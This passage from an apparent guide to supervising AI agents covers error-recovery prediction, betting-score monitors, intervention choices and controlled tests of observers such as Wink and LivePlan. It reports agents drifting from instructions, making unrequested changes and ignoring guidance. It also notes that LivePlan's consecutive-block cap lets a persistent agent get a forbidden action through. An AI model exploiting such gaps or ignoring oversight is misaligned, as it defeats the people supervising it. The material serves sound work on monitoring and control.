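Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and the gap stayed at about 20 percentage points on tasks where all three desktop models made errors. A builder who upgrades from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 should therefore let the model continue more often after an alarm. But the recovery share is a poor way to choose between models. Kimi recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer unresolved per trajectory.

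The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret. The web trajectories came from a different model in a different agent program, and their records lacked the original screenshots, so the difference in tasks may explain only part of the gap. Some errors also began near the end of a run, which left the agent little time to recover.

When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents tended to notice an error within about a step, but the time they needed to correct it varied much more. A monitor that only flags an error may therefore repeat what the agent has already detected.

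The medians cover only the errors that recovered. On desktop tasks, where the median was two steps, 54.8% of errors recovered, and about half of those did so within two steps, which is roughly 27% of all errors. Of the 73% still present after two steps, no more than about 38% would ever recover. Waiting two steps therefore gives a supervisor useful information, because an error that is still present is considerably less likely to recover than a new one.

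Agents often fail a task even after recovering from errors. Among the 727 trajectories with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This isn't proof that recovery causes completion, because agents may be more likely both to recover fully and to succeed on easy tasks. Still, a supervisor should probably treat an unresolved error as just as serious when the agent has fixed another.

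Duan and colleagues also argue that agents learn from recovering. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. But some types of error are easier to fix, and these are overrepresented among the errors agents have already fixed, which could also produce the gap. Either way, the pattern helps predict recovery, so a supervisor has reason to wait if the agent has already fixed the same type of error in the current run.

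### Predicting which errors will last

It is more useful to know which errors will disappear than to know that half of them do. ReCoF, a method that Duan and colleagues built on this dataset, predicts whether an error will disappear at the step where it occurs. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, including any reasoning and screenshots. It combines a set of classifiers trained on past errors and their outcomes with a language model's prediction of whether the agent will recover. The language model's prediction changes how much weight each classifier gets.

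The main score is Macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for errors that recover and errors that don't. The table compares ReCoF with the language model's verdict alone, which matched or beat every other existing method the researchers tried. Precision and recall are for ReCoF's predictions that an error will not recover.

| Agent's model | Macro-F1, verdict alone | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Precision | Recall |
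|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% | 69.6% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% | 71.1% | 58.9% |

If a supervisor intervened whenever ReCoF predicted no recovery, about 30% of its interventions would go to errors that the agent would have fixed itself. It would also miss between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that needed intervention. This is better than treating every error alike, but the mistakes make it important to check again after a few more steps.

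The gain for Sonnet 4.5 is only 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.4 points between repeated trainings of ReCoF. For that model, a builder could ask a language model directly and skip the classifiers. The test set was also small, with 238 errors, of which only 23 were unresolved errors by Sonnet 4.5.

Two other facts limit how far the scores apply to a working supervisor. ReCoF is given the step at which the error occurred, whereas a real monitor has to find that step and will sometimes be wrong. Duan and colleagues also tested only the predictions, not interventions, so nobody knows whether acting on ReCoF's output would help agents complete more tasks. It might not, because the supervisor may also be unable to fix an error that the agent can't fix.

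### Accumulating evidence with bets

ReCoF judges one error at a time. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeBet, which gathers evidence over the whole run and intervenes once the total is large enough. SOMA also adds up evidence from repeated scans, but its threshold came from trial and error. LeBet uses a betting score, which can limit the chance of a false intervention across the whole run, even though each check adds a small chance of error.

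The method starts with simple yes-or-no conditions on the trajectory so far, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps". A language model helped propose these conditions, and adding variations and negations brought the total to 5,356. A search then combined conditions into rules. A rule fires when all its conditions hold, and the monitor fires when any rule does. The final monitor had seven rules with ten conditions in total, few enough for a person to read.

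At each step t, the monitor's output Xₜ is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The score starts at 1 and changes by multiplication:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × exp(λXₜ) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ))

Here p is a reference firing rate, and the stake λ controls how strongly each step moves the score. The layer intervenes when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the error budget for the betting part of the method.

In the experiment, p was 0.78, λ was about 0.328 and α was 0.01, so the threshold was 100. With these values, exp(λ) is about 1.388 and the denominator is 0.22 + 0.78 × 1.388, or 1.302. A step on which the monitor fires multiplies the score by 1.388 / 1.302 = 1.0655. A step on which it doesn't fire multiplies the score by 1 / 1.302 = 0.768, which cancels about four firings. The score grows in the long run only if the monitor fires on more than about 81% of steps.

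If the monitor fires at every step, the score takes log 100 / log 1.0655, or 72.6, steps to reach 100. The earliest possible intervention is therefore at step 73, when the score is about 102.6. Two runs that Chen and colleagues describe in detail both stopped at that step.

The limit on false interventions comes from the denominator. If the monitor fires with probability q at the next step, the expected multiplier is

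(1 − q + q × exp(λ)) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ))

This is at most 1 whenever q is at most p. If that holds at every step of a healthy run, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets favourable odds. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100, however long the game lasts. Unlike with a monitor that acts on single alarms, adding more checks therefore doesn't raise the limit.

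### What LeBet saved and what it lost

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on a coding agent that used Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, to solve 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120. The intervention was to stop the run.

| | Failing runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by LeBet | 29 | 3 |
| Allowed to finish | 69 | 19 |
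| Total | 98 | 22 |

Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens. The false-positive rate was 3 of 22 successful runs, or 13.64%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%.

Chen and colleagues also report that the share of finished runs that succeeded rose from 18.33% to 21.59%, but the number of solved issues fell from 22 to 19. The agent used about 24% fewer tokens per solved issue, so a builder who can use the saved tokens on other issues may solve more overall, but the savings don't help a user who needs one particular issue solved.

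The result also depends on the agent's 82% failure rate. If the agent instead succeeded on 82% of 120 runs and LeBet's two error rates stayed the same, LeBet would stop about 13 of the 98 successful runs and 7 of the 22 failing ones.

In one of the three lost successes, the agent had to make the permissions of uploaded files consistent. It changed the relevant setting at step 19, and a test at step 28 confirmed that both kinds of upload now had the same permissions. It then ran more tests and searched the documentation until LeBet stopped it at step 73. The monitor had fired at every step, as it had in a failing run that kept attempting the same impossible edit. The two runs had identical scores throughout, so no threshold could have separated them.

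Some of the rules explain this. One fires if the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps ago, which is true at the beginning of every run. Another can fire just because the agent has repeated few actions. These conditions can help identify failing runs statistically, but each one alone gives little indication of what has gone wrong. A person can see this weakness by reading the rules, which would not be possible with a neural network's score.

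### What the guarantee assumes

The 1% limit, α, applies only to runs in which the monitor fires rarely enough. LeBet allows a share of successful runs, ε₀, to break this condition, and this share was 10% in the experiment. If the true firing rates were known, the limit on false interventions would be α + ε₀, or 11%. Learning the rules from a finite sample loosens the limit further, so an observed rate of 13.64% does not contradict it.

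The full guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is exchangeability within each class, which means that a new successful run comes from the same mix as the earlier successful runs, and likewise for failing runs. A new model, new tools or a different kind of task can break this assumption. The builder would then have to collect new runs and learn the rules again.

The other assumption is stability, which means that removing or replacing training runs should barely change how often the learned monitor fires. This is hard to satisfy when a search chooses among thousands of conditions and the training set contains only 34 successful runs. Good results on the training data also don't show that the assumption holds.

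Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only how often LeBet intervenes in runs that don't need it and how often it misses runs that do. Chen and colleagues point out that the effect of the chosen action depends on the application.

### Language models tend to step in early

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are bad at holding back, which is a problem for builders who want a model, rather than statistics, to decide when to intervene. In the paper's simulated tutoring experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acts as a student and solves a problem in writing. A stronger model, acting as the teacher, sees the reasoning 50 characters at a time and chooses after each piece whether to wait or intervene. It can intervene only once.

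Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, four teacher models intervened 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the student's reasoning. On problems that the student would have solved alone, GPT-5.2 intervened 98% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 100%. Both typically intervened before seeing 100 characters, which was usually too early to have found an actual mistake.

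The interventions still helped on balance. They turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. The student answered only 43% of the problems correctly by itself, so many answers needed correcting. Intervening in the same way would do more harm to a stronger agent.

Frequent checking probably isn't the whole explanation, since Teo and colleagues got similar results when they showed the reasoning in 300-character pieces. They also got similar results when the prompt told the teacher to intervene only if truly necessary, so a builder should not expect a sentence in the monitor's prompt to solve the problem.

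Giving the teacher more information helped more. In another condition, the teacher received the whole solution and was told whether the answer was correct before deciding whether to intervene. Interventions fell to 54% of problems, and to under 3% of those that the student had solved. Only 1.2% of these interventions turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A supervisor can't have the outcome of a run in advance, but it can get some of the same information by running a test before deciding.

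For comparison, 50 people took the teacher's role on 30 brain teasers, with half of the people in each condition. Without knowing the outcome, people intervened in 74% of cases and models in 94%. On average, people intervened after seeing 74% of the reasoning, and models after seeing 24%. On the six teasers that the student would have solved, people intervened in 37% of cases and models in 72%.

People are not an ideal standard either. They intervened no less often when they knew the student was right, partly because they sometimes praised a correct answer or pointed out a flawed step on the way to it. That can be good teaching, but an agent gains little from praise. The human comparison is also small, and a student solving a riddle is quite different from an agent with tools. Still, the results are a good reason to have a language-model monitor report its observations and to use a separate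 rule to decide whether to intervene.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Such a rule can compare intervening now with waiting k steps and looking again. Let r be the chance that the problem resolves itself during the wait, W the loss from waiting if it doesn't, and I the loss from an intervention that turns out to be unnecessary. The supervisor should intervene now if

(1 − r) × W > r × I

This rule applies the condition from Anderson and colleagues to a single alarm. A necessary intervention takes the same effort now or later, so that effort doesn't affect the comparison. The rule assumes that a later intervention works as well as an early one. If the later one works less well, W should include the difference.

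The desktop results from ReInBench give a rough value for r. About 27% of errors disappeared within two steps, so with W equal to two steps, the left side is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. Waiting is better only if an unnecessary intervention would lose more than 1.46 / 0.27, or about 5.4 steps. The supervisor should send a one-step reminder immediately but wait before triggering a full eight-step replan. With each model's own recovery rate and the same median of two steps, the break-even point is about four steps for Sonnet 4.5 and seven for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

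Builders can estimate r for their own agent by letting the monitor record alarms without intervening. For each type of alarm, they count how often the problem has gone away two or three steps later. Separate counts matter because a missing edit and a repeated failure may have very different chances of clearing.

An irreversible action changes W. Suppose the agent is about to delete a database, and the loss would equal 1,000 steps of work. Even if the agent has a 95% chance of stopping itself in time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 steps, far more than a short pause to check would take. The supervisor should hold such an action whenever an alarm is open.

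Applied to the invoicing run, the rule treats the alarms differently. The chances in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Alarm | Chance that the agent resolves it alone | Loss from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: no file has changed | High, since reading usually leads to an edit | A few steps | Wait |
| Step 11: a test result repeats | Moderate | Two steps | Wait before replanning |
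| Step 13: the last four steps repeat the four before | Low | More of the remaining 47 steps | Intervene |
| Step 23: a plan item breaks the interface rule | Low | Long reasoning about a choice that belongs to the user | Intervene |

The agent can undo any of its next actions because it edits its own copy of the library and can restore the old version. At step 11, an eight-step replan is worth delaying, since 0.27 × 8 = 2.16 is more than 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. By step 13, the agent has completed another round of the loop. If r has fallen to 10%, the replan is no longer worth delaying, since 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 is less than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

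LeBet's settings would not work here. Even if its monitor fired at every step, the score would reach only about 45 by the agent's 60-step limit. A builder would have to learn new settings from runs of this length.

The alarm at step 23 justifies intervening before the agent edits anything. The edit would be easy to undo, but waiting can't settle a choice that belongs to the user. If the agent's next command would instead publish the changed library to the three packages that use it, the supervisor should block the command before working out what else to do.

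## Choosing the intervention

By step 13 of the invoicing run, the supervisor has good reason to act, but it could do anything from sending one sentence to ending the run. The table lists seven interventions in order of how much control they take from the agent.

| Intervention | Problem it suits | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of what has happened | A repeated action or a forgotten instruction | A sentence of context | The agent ignores it, or drops sensible work |
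| Specific guidance | An error with a known correction | A model call, unless the message is fixed | The advice is wrong and the agent follows it |
| Forced replan | A plan that keeps failing or breaks a rule | Several steps | The new plan is worse than the old one |
| Undoing the last action | A harmful change that the program can reverse | The work undone, plus a saved copy of the earlier state | The agent does the same thing again |
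| Restart with a cleaned context | A context full of errors or wrong assumptions | Any progress that nobody saved | The new context omits a constraint or a failed attempt |
| Handover to a person | A choice that belongs to someone else | That person's time, and a wait | The person gets too little information to help |
| Stopping | Serious danger, or almost no chance of success | The whole task | The run would have succeeded |

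It usually makes sense to start with the mildest intervention that could fix the problem and move down the table if the problem persists. Some diagnoses rule out the mild options. For example, a reminder can't settle a conflict between two of the user's requirements.

### When a reminder is enough

Agents often stop repeating themselves without being sent a message. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, ran a pilot study with two models on 30 Python bugs. Each model tried each bug once without supervision and once with each of three detectors, which sent the agent a message after an alarm. Yang and colleagues then replayed the detectors on the unsupervised runs to see what the agent did at the points where it would have received a message.

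Without messages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times. Each time, it did something else at the next step and didn't repeat a call again. With messages, it did something else at the next step in 4 of 5, 7 of 12 and 8 of 9 cases, depending on the detector. Three cases are far too few to show that messages slow recovery, and the other model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, never repeated a call in its unsupervised runs. Still, Yang and colleagues raised their alarm threshold from two identical calls to three, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

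Messages may help more with longer loops. Only one detector, which compares stretches of a run by numerical similarity, found many of these loops. With DeepSeek, the same pattern returned after 22 of 36 alarms without messages and 14 of 28 with them. With Qwen, it returned after 12 of 19 alarms without messages and 6 of 17 with them. Both models repeated the pattern less often with messages, but several alarms can come from one run, so the effective samples are smaller than these counts.

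A reminder can also interrupt a good response to an error. In one unsupervised run, the agent found that the testing tool pytest was missing and installed it. The supervised agent, reminded to think about the cause of the error, tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after more failures.

The main experiment tested three models on 90 bugs in three programming languages. It compared unsupervised runs with runs that received one of four kinds of message. The middle column gives the share of valid alarms after which the agent made a substantive correction, as judged mostly by a language model.

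| Message | Substantive corrections | Bugs fixed, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 101 |
| Reminder of what happened | 67.8% | 105 |
| Reminder with fixed guidance | 59.2% | 104 |
| Reminder and tool result in a structured format | 52.6% | 99 |
| Advice from another model | 56.1% | 103 |

The plain reminder did best, but the small differences in bugs fixed could be due to chance. The correction rates come only from supervised runs, so they include agents that would have corrected themselves anyway. Fixed guidance seemed more useful when the remedy was obvious. For example, when an agent tried to edit a file it hadn't read, it made a proper correction in 11 of 14 cases with guidance and 9 of 16 with only a reminder.

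Where the message appears can matter as much as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave six models the same errors, either in the usual tool message or in a separate note from the surrounding program. Five of the models corrected a fixable error in only 2–80% of cases when it came in the tool message, but acted correctly almost always when it came in the note. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, kept going after a note in cases where it should have stopped. Builders should therefore test each placement on each model, and include cases where the right response is to give up.

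### Guidance from an observer that runs alongside the agent

Wink is a supervisory layer that Meta uses with its coding agent (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026). A language model, called the observer, reads the agent's trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If the observer finds a problem, the surrounding program inserts instructions into the agent's context without showing them to the user.

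The observer looks for three categories of misbehaviour. Before using it to intervene, Nanda and colleagues estimated how common they were in about 42,900 real runs:

- specification drift, in which the agent doesn't follow instructions (16.0% of runs) or makes changes that nobody requested (6.6%)
- reasoning problems, meaning loops (5.2%)
- tool call failures, in which the agent keeps making faulty calls without correcting them (14.0%)

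At least one problem occurred in 29.2% of runs, and some runs had several. A newer model doesn't necessarily solve all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs versus 18.7%) but looped more often (3.6% versus 2.2%).

The agent recovered in 90.9% of runs where Wink intervened once and 79.1% of runs where it intervened several times. When the misbehaviour was a loop, the rate with several interventions was 73.8%. A run counted as recovered if a language-model judge found that the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress.

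The 90.9% figure overstates how well Wink works. A run is more likely to have just one intervention if that intervention succeeds, so the easiest cases end up in that group. Across both groups, the rate was 84.9%. The evaluation also had no comparison group of agents left alone, and Duan and colleagues found that agents fixed about half of their errors without help.

Nanda and colleagues' two controlled comparisons are more informative and show much smaller effects. In one, the observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched, and in 15.1% when it could also intervene. In the other, half of live traffic used Wink for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, token use per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often. These savings are worthwhile at Meta's scale, but none of these figures measures whether the agent's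 code was better.

When the agent didn't recover, it was most often because it ignored the guidance (37% of the cases that the researchers examined by hand). Guidance also sometimes arrived after the agent had fixed the problem, because the observer works in parallel with the agent. The program could avoid this by checking that the problem still exists just before it inserts the message.

The best evidence that guidance can cause a recovery comes from Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*. Their system diagnoses a failure, retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries, and uses them to advise the agent. They split each of 200 runs into two copies at the moment of intervention and advised the agent in only one. The agent overcame the immediate problem in 60.5% of the advised copies and 33.5% of the unadvised copies. The advised copy scored higher at the end in 74 pairs, lower in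 25, and the same in 101.

Ji and colleagues also tested Wink's approach with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four benchmarks. The approach did better than the unsupervised agent on shopping and app tasks, but worse on software issues and web navigation. Without its check for whether help was necessary, their own system earned an average reward of 0.136 on the shopping benchmark, below the 0.170 that the agent earned alone.

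### Separating the value of timing from that of content

LivePlan, a supervisor for programming agents, uses fixed rules to decide when to intervene and a language model to decide what to say. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026), the paper that introduces it, argues that a model asked to diagnose and advise in one step has an incentive to find a problem.

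LivePlan labels each step with its phase: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, editing or validating. It checks every proposed action before it runs and treats problems in one of two ways:

- It blocks the action if the agent is skipping a phase, such as submitting a fix without testing it, or is going round in circles.
- It allows the action but adds advice if the agent revisits an earlier action or spends too long in one phase.

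A stretch in one phase is "too long" when it exceeds seven steps. In unsupervised runs, the longest such stretch averaged 5.6 steps when the agent solved the issue and 7.6 when it didn't. Because these averages are close, many successful runs probably exceed the limit too, which is a good reason not to block an agent for exceeding it. LivePlan can block at most five actions in a row. It consults the advising model at most once every five steps and otherwise uses a predefined message.

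Liu and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. One kept the rules but used only predefined messages. The other dropped the rules and called the advising model every five steps. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Pro issues each version solved.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Predefined messages, timed by the rules | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
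| Model's advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

Replacing predefined messages with a model's advice added 9.1 and 9.5 percentage points for the two weaker agents and 3.8 for MiniMax. Replacing the fixed schedule with rules added 5.3, 2.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Content therefore mattered more than timing for the two weaker agents, and about equally for MiniMax. However, the rules also let the supervisor block actions, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

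Timing seems to matter mainly for avoiding harm. Across the three models, agents given advice every five steps solved 99 issues that they had failed without supervision, but failed 44 that they had solved. With LivePlan, they gained 92 issues and lost 11. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since 12–20% of the issues had different outcomes in two unsupervised runs. When Liu and colleagues excluded those issues, LivePlan's gain over no supervision shrank from 12.3 to 7.2 points, from 15.2 to 9.9 and from 5.5 to 3.4 for the three models. For Gemini, the advantage of LivePlan's rules over the fixed schedule almost disappeared (0.5 points).

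LivePlan's gain from a model's advice seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that such advice did no better than a plain reminder. The strength of the adviser may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose advisers stronger than the agents, such as GPT-5.2-Codex for DeepSeek-V3, whereas Yang and colleagues used a fast auxiliary model. Part of LivePlan's gain may therefore come from access to a stronger model, and a builder whose agent already runs on the strongest model available should expect a smaller gain.

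Even correct advice can come too early. In one run, LivePlan told MiniMax to start editing at step 14 and named all the necessary changes. The agent made some of them, later reversed one and submitted an incomplete fix. Without supervision, it read code until step 24 and then solved the issue. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent not following the advice, but it may have needed the extra reading.

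### Replanning, undoing and restarting

A forced replan is riskier than advice about the next step because one mistake can affect the rest of the run. Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with SAGE, a system in which a model reads a completed run, writes a new plan and makes the agent start again. With DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax, SAGE solved fewer issues than the unsupervised agent, but with Gemini it solved more (18.2%, compared with 13.2%). In one failure, the new plan was to add a class to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a fix, although it had solved the same issue without the plan.

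A supervisor can force a replan more safely by giving the agent the evidence against its old plan and letting the agent write the new one. The supervisor can then check that the files named in the new plan exist and that no step breaks a constraint.

Undoing an action is useful when the action left the task in a worse state, as when an edit stops the program from running. This is easy for a coding agent if the software running the agent saves the files before each edit, but a sent email or a payment can't be undone this way. LivePlan's blocks avoid this problem by rejecting the action before it runs. After an undo, the agent's context should still include what it tried and why the supervisor reversed it. In the DeLoop experiments, a model repeated its latest call far more often when the record of that call was missing.

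A restart makes sense when the context is misleading the agent, as inherited histories did in the goal-drift experiments. The new context should contain the original task, the constraints, the current state of the files and a list of failed attempts. Restarting doesn't undo changes the agent has already made, so the supervisor may have to reverse some of them first.

### Handing over the task, or ending it

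Before involving a person, a supervisor can hand the task to a stronger model. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 300 tasks to compare two rules for when to do this. Handing over when failure seemed likely led to handovers in 48% of tasks and success in 37%. Handing over when the stronger model seemed likely to help reduced handovers to 35% and raised success to 45%. A high risk of failure is a poor reason to hand over a task if the stronger model would fail too. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

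The handover can also be temporary. *AgentCollab* (2026) describes a system that gives a larger model control for a limited budget. If the agent keeps getting stuck, the budget grows, up to a maximum.

In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) designed a monitor for low-code agents, which people can build with little programming. The monitor hands over to a person when the agent repeats a call about three times, takes unusually long, or faces a task that is too complex or needs human judgement. The person doesn't have to start again, because they receive the original request, the conversation, partial results, the state of the task, and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it couldn't continue.

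Xu reports that the monitor raised the success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%, while runs took about 12.3 times as long. But there were only three handovers to a person in 517 monitored runs, and only one ended in success, so handovers can't explain the 44 additional successes. The average run took about 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it, which is too short for even one call to a language model. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the real benefits or delays of handing over to a person, though the list of what to pass on is sensible.

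The supervisor should stop the run when continuing could cause serious harm or when success is so unlikely that the remaining budget is better used elsewhere. It should avoid stopping halfway through a command, because that could leave files in an inconsistent state. Chen and colleagues had LeBet wait for the current tool calls to finish and then stop the run before the next model call. The supervisor should also report what the agent has changed and what remains undone, so that the user can resume the task.

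### When the supervisor makes planning unstable

A supervisor can cause the constant replanning it is supposed to prevent. Suppose it tells an agent to stop reading and start editing. The agent changes its plan, but its first edit fails because it hasn't read enough. The supervisor then tells it to investigate further, and the agent changes its plan again. Each message responds to a real problem, but the agent never has time to finish either plan.

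Delay makes this worse because the supervisor responds to a situation that has already changed. In one of the LivePlan comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 received advice every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the code containing the bug, but the adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it and said to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a fix only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to give up.

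A supervisor can also intervene too often. When Yang and colleagues used advice from another model, one detector raised 1,124 alarms, and 974 of them came in runs of consecutive steps. The longest run lasted 30 steps. No other kind of message produced such runs, but the difference may come from how the program suppressed repeated alarms rather than from the advice. AgentTether also intervened far more often in the banking tasks it lost than in those it rescued, and Zhao and colleagues regard the balance between timely correction and excessive control as an open problem. The risk is greatest for agents that rarely need help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that intervention consistently made agents with high success rates do worse.

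One remedy is a minimum gap between interventions. If the last one was at step t₀, the next must wait until

t − t₀ ≥ Δ

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses this rule for deployed models, with separate gaps for retraining and rolling back a model. An agent's supervisor could use a gap of two or three steps after a reminder, because agents that fix their own errors often do so in about that time. It could use a longer gap after a forced replan. The gap shouldn't apply to blocks on irreversible commands.

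Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm. Suppose a monitor's risk scores over six steps are 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.38. With a single threshold of 0.60, the alarm starts three times. If it starts at 0.60 but ends only when the score falls below 0.40, there is one alarm, which lasts until the sixth step. The supervisor can then treat the episode as one problem and judge whether its first message worked.

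The per-run limit on interventions, which guarantees that the run ends, also limits repeated correction. LivePlan's cap of five doesn't limit the total, because it counts only consecutive blocks. After five, the next action goes through and the count returns to zero, so the supervisor can block another five. This prevents a permanent standstill, but it also lets an agent get a forbidden action through by persisting. A check on deleting data or making payments should therefore have no such cap. When the supervisor reaches its limit for the run, it should hand over or stop the run, because a struggling agent would be left unsupervised if the supervisor merely stopped intervening.

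### Interventions for the invoicing run

For the invoicing agent, a gap of five steps between interventions and a limit of three interventions are enough. The table starts at step 13, with the first alarm worth acting on. We assume that no intervention changes the agent's behavior, because a successful one would change the later steps.

| Step | Problem | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Two edits that alternate | Reminder, with a higher effort setting for the next step |
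| 18 | The same loop | Block the edit, restore `total()` and require a new plan |
| 23 | A plan item that breaks the interface rule | Reject the item and ask the user |

The reminder at step 13 only needs to contain the facts: "Your last four edits alternate between two versions of `total()`. The test gives 41.31 with one and 41.29 with the other." It shouldn't include a fix, because the monitor doesn't have one.

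At step 18, the agent is about to make the first edit for the fourth time. Blocking the edit avoids another useless test. Restoring the original `total()` gives the agent a clean starting point. The new plan must include something other than the two failed edits. A complete restart would add little, since the context is still short and the agent hasn't forgotten the rule about the interface.

At step 23, the choice belongs to the user. If the `rounding` argument makes the test pass in a copy of the library, the supervisor can send a short summary:

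> The invoice test expects 41.30. Rounding each line gives 41.31, and rounding the total gives 41.29. Adding an argument to `total()` makes the test pass in a copy of the code, but it changes the public interface, and other packages call `total()` in 14 places. Is 41.30 correct? If so, may the interface change?

The agent should pause until the user answers, which also avoids the 26,000 tokens of reasoning at steps 24 to 26. If no answer comes, the supervisor should leave the original `total()` in place, end the run and report that the test still fails.

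## Testing whether supervision helps before relying on it

A builder can't tell from the invoicing run alone whether the planned interventions would help, though they look sensible. To find out, the builder has to run the same tasks with and without the supervisory layer and compare the outcomes.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

A recovery is a task that fails without supervision and succeeds with it. A disruption is a task that succeeds without supervision and fails with it. Vasudev and colleagues counted both in February 2026, in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*. In one of their tests, the agent Qwen-3-8B answered the same 100 questions with and without a supervisor:

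| | Succeeds with supervision | Fails with supervision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without supervision | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Fails without supervision | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The supervisor recovered 7 tasks and disrupted 11, so the success rate fell from 58% to 54%. The baseline failure rate, p, is 42/100, or 0.42. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failures that turn into successes, which is 7/42, or about 0.17. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that turn into failures, which is 11/58, or about 0.19. Recoveries make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so

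change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In this test, the change is 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04. Supervision helps when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > d / (r + d)

The threshold for this agent is 0.19 / 0.36, or about 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so supervision did more harm than good.

Within a single test, the condition just means that recoveries outnumber disruptions. It is more useful for predicting how the same layer would perform at a different failure rate. If the agent failed 70% of its tasks and r and d stayed the same, supervision would add about 6 points. But r and d may well change, since failures on harder tasks are probably harder to reverse.

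The formula also weights recoveries and disruptions equally. Preventing one deleted database could be worth disrupting several bug fixes, so a builder should record serious harm separately.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The supervisor in these experiments was a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that estimated the risk that each action would lead to failure, with an AUROC of 0.936. When the estimated risk passed a threshold, the supervisory layer either undid the action or added a warning to the agent's context.

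Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and GAIA, and two of them on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They ran every task with three seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices). The table shows success rates with a calibrated critic, whose probabilities they had adjusted to match observed frequencies.

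| Benchmark | Agent | No supervision | Action undone | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
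| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0% | – |

Vasudev and colleagues highlight that MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA when the layer undid its actions. The same agent lost 30 points on GAIA, but that test had only 30 tasks. The best result was a gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where warnings from the uncalibrated critic raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The evidence for that gain is weak. The gain was the largest among eight combinations of agent and intervention on ALFWorld, and the test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The one-sided p-value was 0.014. If that figure is uncorrected, a standard correction for the four main versions of the intervention would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of direction rather than a precise estimate.

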